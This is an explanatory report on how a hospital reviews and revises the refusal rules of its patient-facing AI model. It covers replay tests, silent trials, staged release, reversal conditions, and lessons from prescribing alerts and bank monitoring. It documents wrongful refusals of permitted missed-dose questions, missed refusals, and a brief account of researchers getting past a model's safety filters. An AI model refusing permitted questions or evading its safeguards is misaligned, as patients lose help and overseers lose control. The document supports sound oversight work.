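Hospitals can easily leave out the people a rule affects when they review it. For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 people at a Boston hospital about the pop-up alerts in its patient records. Clinicians had some part in developing new alerts but none in deciding which old ones to change or retire.

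Banks use committees drawn from several departments to review the software that looks for money laundering. In *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which regulates the city's banks, commends one bank whose committee included compliance, technology, operations and business staff. The committee recorded its discussions and the reasons for its decisions.

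### The questions and the decision

The meeting takes six questions in order:

1. Is the log complete, and do its labels match what the assistant said?
2. Does the reason for the rule still hold under current law, medicine labels and the provider's terms?
3. Which refusals were wrongful, which answers were missed refusals, and who bore the cost?
4. Which layer of software caused each error, and can the hospital change it?
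5. What is the smallest change that would correct the errors?
6. What result would make the group reverse the change?

A group that started with the fifth question might rewrite its instructions when a filter was at fault. In this case, the fourth question separates two problems. The model refused the missed-dose questions because it was following the hospital's instructions, so new wording could help. In the eight late missed refusals, the model broke a rule it already had, so rewording the rule would do little. The engineer will instead try an output filter that reads the whole conversation.

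On the second question, the lawyer thinks the provider's terms restrict tailored advice but don't prevent the assistant from repeating a leaflet. The group then considers five possible decisions and applies different ones to different parts of the category.

| Decision | Evidence that would support it | Outcome in this review |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Few errors, and the reason still holds | Keep the refusal for halving, raising, tapering or stopping a medicine |
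| Narrow | Wrongful refusals cluster in one kind of request | Allow the leaflet's instruction on a single missed dose, for an approved list of medicines |
| Widen | Missed refusals cluster just outside the scope | Rejected, because the 20 missed refusals were already within the scope |
| Replace with a partial answer | The assistant can safely give part of what the patient wants | For missed doses of other medicines, give the leaflet's warning and offer a call from a pharmacist |
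| Retire | The risk has gone, or another control deals with it | Rejected, because wrong dose changes can still cause serious harm |

### Testing on old and new cases

The engineer replays the 300 sampled refusals with the draft instructions. The assistant now answers 39 of the 42 missed-dose questions it had wrongly refused. It also answers three of the 240 requests it had rightly refused. In all three, a patient asked whether to take a double dose to catch up.

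Each sampled refusal represents 15 in the month, so the draft would prevent about 585 wrongful refusals but lead the assistant to answer about 45 requests it should refuse. The group rejects the draft, even though it would prevent 13 times as many errors as it would add, because a double dose of some heart medicines can put a patient in hospital. With a second draft, the assistant answers 38 of the 42 wrongly refused requests and none of the 240 correctly refused ones.

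By the rule of three, finding no errors in 240 cases is still consistent with an error rate of up to 1.25%, the same rate the first draft produced. The old cases also favour the revised draft, because the people who wrote it had those cases in mind.

Two pharmacists who haven't seen the draft therefore write 120 new questions, half of them just inside the new boundary and half just outside. Some are written as messages from patients asking again after a refusal. The engineer also runs the probes for the other categories, since a permissive sentence about missed doses could make the model more willing to discuss tapering.

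### A silent trial on live traffic

In a silent trial, or shadow deployment, software sends a copy of each live request to the draft version and stores the reply, while the patient sees only the current version's reply. Over two weeks, the draft version answers about 270 missed-dose questions that the current version refuses. The pharmacists read all the replies in about 13 hours and find two wrong answers. Both concern a contraceptive pill whose leaflet instructions depend on how late the dose is, so the group moves that pill to the list for partial answers.

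Live cases can reveal problems that did not show up in earlier data. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts kidney blockage in infants. It scored 0.90 in development but only 0.50 on new patients, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the image format had changed. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets.

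*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) found a similar benefit in experiments on software upgrades for embodied agents, such as robots. Shadow deployment revealed departures from policy that isolated tests had missed, an average of 17 per run.

Some faults appear as soon as a rule is used. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) tested a monitor for an AI agent, with one rule that checked for repeated text as a sign of fabrication. On the first live run, the rule wrongly flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared. The developers corrected it that day, and the monitor raised no alarms in the 26-day trial that followed. The trial is good evidence about false alarms, but little evidence of whether the monitor would catch a real fabrication.

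Silent trials have no standard length. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on medical AI in use, notes the lack of formal guidance on silent evaluation. The hospital that Khan and Schnipper studied usually runs new alerts silently for a few weeks, and sometimes for a month.

Unlike a trial of a kidney model, a silent trial of a chatbot can fairly test only the draft's next reply, because the patient's next message depends on the reply she saw. It can't fairly test how the conversation would have continued after that.

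At least one provider has measured refusals on live traffic this way. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's filters for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic ran a new version silently on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls the 0.05% rate an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The improvement may be smaller, because Cunningham and colleagues also list a rate of 0.073% for the previous generation. Two intermediate designs flagged fewer queries than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries flagged, which could include some that were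 rightly flagged.

The original 0.38% came from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, in which the filters' effect amounted to about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic found that this increase was not statistically significant. But *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports false alarms on 1.50% of the questions in a general chemistry test and 26.05% of those in a much harder one. A research chemist could therefore have about a quarter of her questions blocked while the overall refusal rate barely changed. For the same reason, the hospital should break down its own silent results by category and user group.

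### Release, reversal and the written record

The group gives the new version to a random 10% of patients for two weeks, then to half of them for two weeks, then to everyone. It assigns patients rather than individual requests, so that no patient switches back and forth between rules. The first stage should produce only about 27 newly answered missed-dose questions, enough to reveal an obvious error or a logging fault but not a rare mistake. The second should produce about 130, and the pharmacists read all the answers from both stages.

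Urgent restrictions can't wait for these stages. If the assistant starts writing schedules for stopping epilepsy drugs, the group should block them the same day and test the block afterwards.

Before the first stage, the group writes down what would make it restore the old version:

- an answer that could cause serious harm
- more than two other wrong answers about missed doses in either stage
- any request that still has no outcome in the log after an hour
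- a jump in refusals or answers in another category, confirmed by a quick check

The chief pharmacist or the engineer on duty can restore the old instructions without a meeting. Setting the conditions for doing so beforehand makes it harder for people who have spent weeks on the change to explain away a bad result. The engineer also rehearses the reversal. Reversing the change doesn't undo advice that patients have already read, so a pharmacist must be able to find and phone those patients.

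*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a software gateway that enforces a company's rules on the use of several suppliers' models and helps with reversal and record-keeping. Administrators can see both the version of the rules they saved and the version in force, which may differ for a time. If a new version fails to load, the gateway keeps the last one that worked. It also saves each policy change and its log entry together, so neither can exist without the other.

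The hospital's written record should contain the old and new wording, the evidence, the names of those present, any disagreement and the reasons for rejecting other options. It should also give the test results, the conditions for reversing the change and the time each group of patients received the new version. Trial results can also help to configure a system and prepare its safety case, a written argument that the system is safe to use. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that results from running an X-ray system in shadow mode in Britain's National Health Service helped with both.

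### What the hospital can change and what only the provider can

The hospital could rewrite its missed-dose rule because its own instructions caused the refusals. If the provider's filter had caused them, the hospital could only have asked for a change or chosen another model.

| Part of the service | What the hospital controls | What the provider controls |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Which available version to use | Training, updates and retirement |
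| Instructions and document library | Their full contents | Any instructions it adds itself |
| Filters | Those the hospital installs | The rules, thresholds and timing of its own filters |
| Second model after a block | Whether to use one, if the provider offers it | Which requests its filters block |
| Less restricted access | Whether to apply | Whom it approves |

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how a provider narrowed a category of blocked queries. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, a filter blocked almost all biology queries and rerouted them to a less capable model. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the filter's rules to exclude harmless uses, consulted experts, retrained the filter and checked it again. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related reroutings fell by about 85%. The company expected fewer interruptions to everyday health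 questions and clinical work. Deployers could not have unblocked these uses by editing their prompts.

A deployer can often pin its service to a dated model version, which keeps the trained model the same until the provider retires it but doesn't necessarily freeze the filters around it. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that Anthropic can retune its filters at any time. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the new biology filter reached the company's own platforms on 6 August 2026, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. Two hospitals using the same model through different clouds could therefore have had different requests refused for a time.

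A deployer may have trouble detecting a narrow change unless someone tells it about the change. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected its restrictions on help with developing advanced AI to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company first applied them without telling users, then apologised and made them visible. A medical restriction of the same size would affect only 60 of the hospital's 200,000 monthly requests.

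The contract should therefore require notice of changes to filters as well as models, and state how long the old version will stay available. If case tests take two weeks, the silent trial two and the staged release four, they take 56 days in total. Sixty days' notice of a model's retirement would leave only four days for everything else, so the hospital should ask for at least 90 days.

Some providers will relax their restrictions for approved customers. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that already have service agreements, after considering their governance and safety controls. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces a system that will store monitoring data in infrastructure the customer controls. One bank, quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier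 Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, said, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Holding the data would help the bank investigate a block, but wouldn't in itself let it change the filter.

Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests through a feedback button and says the reports help it narrow its filters. The hospital's patients won't know whose software refused them, so the hospital needs its own button. The button could send the request number to the pharmacists, and the engineer could send the provider any cases that trace back to it, without the patients' details. Staff should be able to use the same route to report answers that the assistant should have refused.

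### Evidence from prescribing alerts and bank monitoring

Hospitals have years of experience with prescribing alerts, which warn doctors about allergies, interactions or unusual doses. Doctors can usually override them. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, reports average override rates of 46.2% to 96.2%. For dose alerts the range was 82% to 96.8%, and assessors judged 43.9% to 88.8% of those overrides appropriate.

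An alert can be useful even if doctors often override it. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted 7,098 alerts in one Saudi hospital in 2020 and found that doctors overrode 92.2% of them. The most common reasons were that the doctor would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%), so in about 60% of overrides the doctor claimed to be following the advice. A committee that retired alerts based only on their override rates could remove useful ones.

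Removing trivial alerts may make doctors take the others more seriously, although the evidence is indirect. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied clinics linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had screened their interaction alerts to minimize unimportant ones. Doctors accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts, a high rate compared with the other studies. But the study had no comparison group, so something else about the clinics could explain the result. The researchers checked 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and judged 68.2% appropriate.

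A committee can meet regularly and still remove very few alerts. At the hospital in Boston, according to Khan and Schnipper, staff meet monthly to look at alerts that doctors usually accept 1% of the time or less. They propose removals to the groups that approved the alerts, but those groups are often reluctant to agree. The hospital has thousands of alerts and retires between zero and two a month. At two a month, removing a tenth of 2,000 alerts would take more than eight years. The study covers one hospital, and only 15 of its participants were clinicians who received the alerts.

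Alerts can also fail without anyone noticing. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal analysis of faulty medical software, quotes a 2016 study by Adam Wright and others, which concluded that such malfunctions are widespread and that existing checks don't catch them before they reach users. In one of that study's cases, an alert reminding doctors to test the thyroid function of patients taking the heart drug amiodarone stopped working after another system changed the drug's internal code. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more malfunctions, including alerts that appeared when they shouldn't have and alerts that failed to appear. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists causes much like those of drift in refusals, including changes in clinical advice,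 working practices, software and hospital policy.

Banks have a useful method for testing a rule's threshold, called above-the-line and below-the-line testing. Suppose a bank's monitoring software raises an alert when a customer's weekly cash deposits exceed $9,000. Investigators check cases on both sides of that threshold. If they find one suspicious case among 100 just above it and none among 100 just below, the bank could consider raising it. If they find six just below, the threshold is too high, and a review limited to alerts would have missed those cases.

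The HKMA found banks using this method and holding reviews every 12 to 24 months, with extra reviews after events such as a surge in alerts. It also rebuilt the banks' rules from their written specifications and compared the resulting alerts with the real ones. Most rules worked as intended. In its guidance, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) asks for a review at least once a year, approval of changes by senior staff, and tests before and after each change.

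These comparisons with older systems have limits. A doctor who overrides an alert leaves a record of expert disagreement, but a patient can't override a refusal, and rephrasing her question isn't an expert judgment. A bank's rule always gives the same result for the same transaction, while a language model may refuse a question once and answer it the next time. Sums of money can also be put in order in a way that questions about medicines can't, so "just below the line" has no exact meaning for a written refusal rule. The method applies directly to a filter that scores each message, because the hospital can sample messages just above and below its cut-off. For the model itself, the 120 new questions are a rougher substitute.

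### How reviews go wrong

Reviews that depend on complaints tend to loosen a policy, because people complain about refusals and seldom about answers they wanted. One sign of this bias is a run of changes in the same direction, supported by papers that count only wrongful refusals. Anthropic reported the 85% fall in biology reroutings but not how many harmful requests the new filter missed. It said only that the filter would still "generally trigger" on harmful requests. The hospital can guard against this bias by delaying any vote on a looser rule until pharmacists have read a sample of answers.

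A single incident can lead an organisation to block or flag more. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers got past the model's filters and had it identify software vulnerabilities. After the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on the model. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The company said several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. At the Boston hospital, too, Khan and Schnipper found that leaders often asked for new alerts after a safety event. One interviewee said the balance was tilted towards the view that "over alerting is better than under alerting".

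A rule of this kind is easy to recognise, because its only evidence is one case and it has no end date. The group may need it immediately anyway, in which case it should expire after, say, 30 days unless the group has read a sample of the refusals it caused and voted to keep it.

Approval can also become routine. Every proposal passes at the first meeting, the minutes look alike and nobody asks to see a conversation. Reviewers may also have started using the wrong measure of success. In Boston, the staff who managed the alerts mostly judged them by whether they appeared as designed, while doctors wanted to know whether they changed a patient's care. The Wolfsberg Group's *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I*, from an association of large banks, argues for judging a bank partly by whether it gives the authorities highly useful information. To keep the hospital's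 approvals from becoming routine, the chair could open each meeting with five randomly chosen conversations and have everyone decide on them before hearing the pharmacists' verdicts. An outside pharmacist could attend once a year.

When a category has no real owner, the signs are usually an overdue review, unsettled disputes or a listed owner who has left. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found that studies often called for clear ownership and a way to retire models, but offered little direct evidence of how organisations do either. The hospital should name a deputy for each owner and notify the medical director when a review is two weeks late. If the owner asked for the rule, somebody else should decide whether to retire it, because the sponsoring groups in Boston were reluctant to retire theirs.

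### Frequent change and legal defence

A lawyer might reasonably object that constant revision makes a policy unpredictable and gives an opponent material to use in court. Pharmacists can't explain a rule to patients if it changes every month, and Nippon Life has already cited a change in OpenAI's terms in its lawsuit. Review minutes could also show that a hospital knew about an error and did nothing.

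Leaving the document unchanged doesn't make the assistant predictable, as the jump in refusals between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 showed. A hospital whose model changed that much would have to defend a document that no longer described its service.

The group can also review often without changing the rules often. Most monthly samples should lead to no change in the category. The group can release non-urgent changes together every three months, with a short notice to staff. Dangerous errors are the exception, because a hospital would find it hard to justify leaving one in place for the sake of consistency.

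In the United States, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally prevents a plaintiff from using a safety measure taken after an injury to prove negligence. A court may admit evidence of the measure for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness. The rule doesn't necessarily protect the minutes of the review that led to the change, so the hospital's lawyer should advise on how to write and store them.

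A court will often ask what the hospital knew at the time and whether it acted reasonably. Dated versions, test results and the reasons for leaving a rule unchanged help to answer that. If a patient complained that the assistant refused her missed-dose question during the silent trial, the hospital could show that it had found the problem, had a correction ready and was checking that it wouldn't lead the assistant to tell someone to take a double dose.
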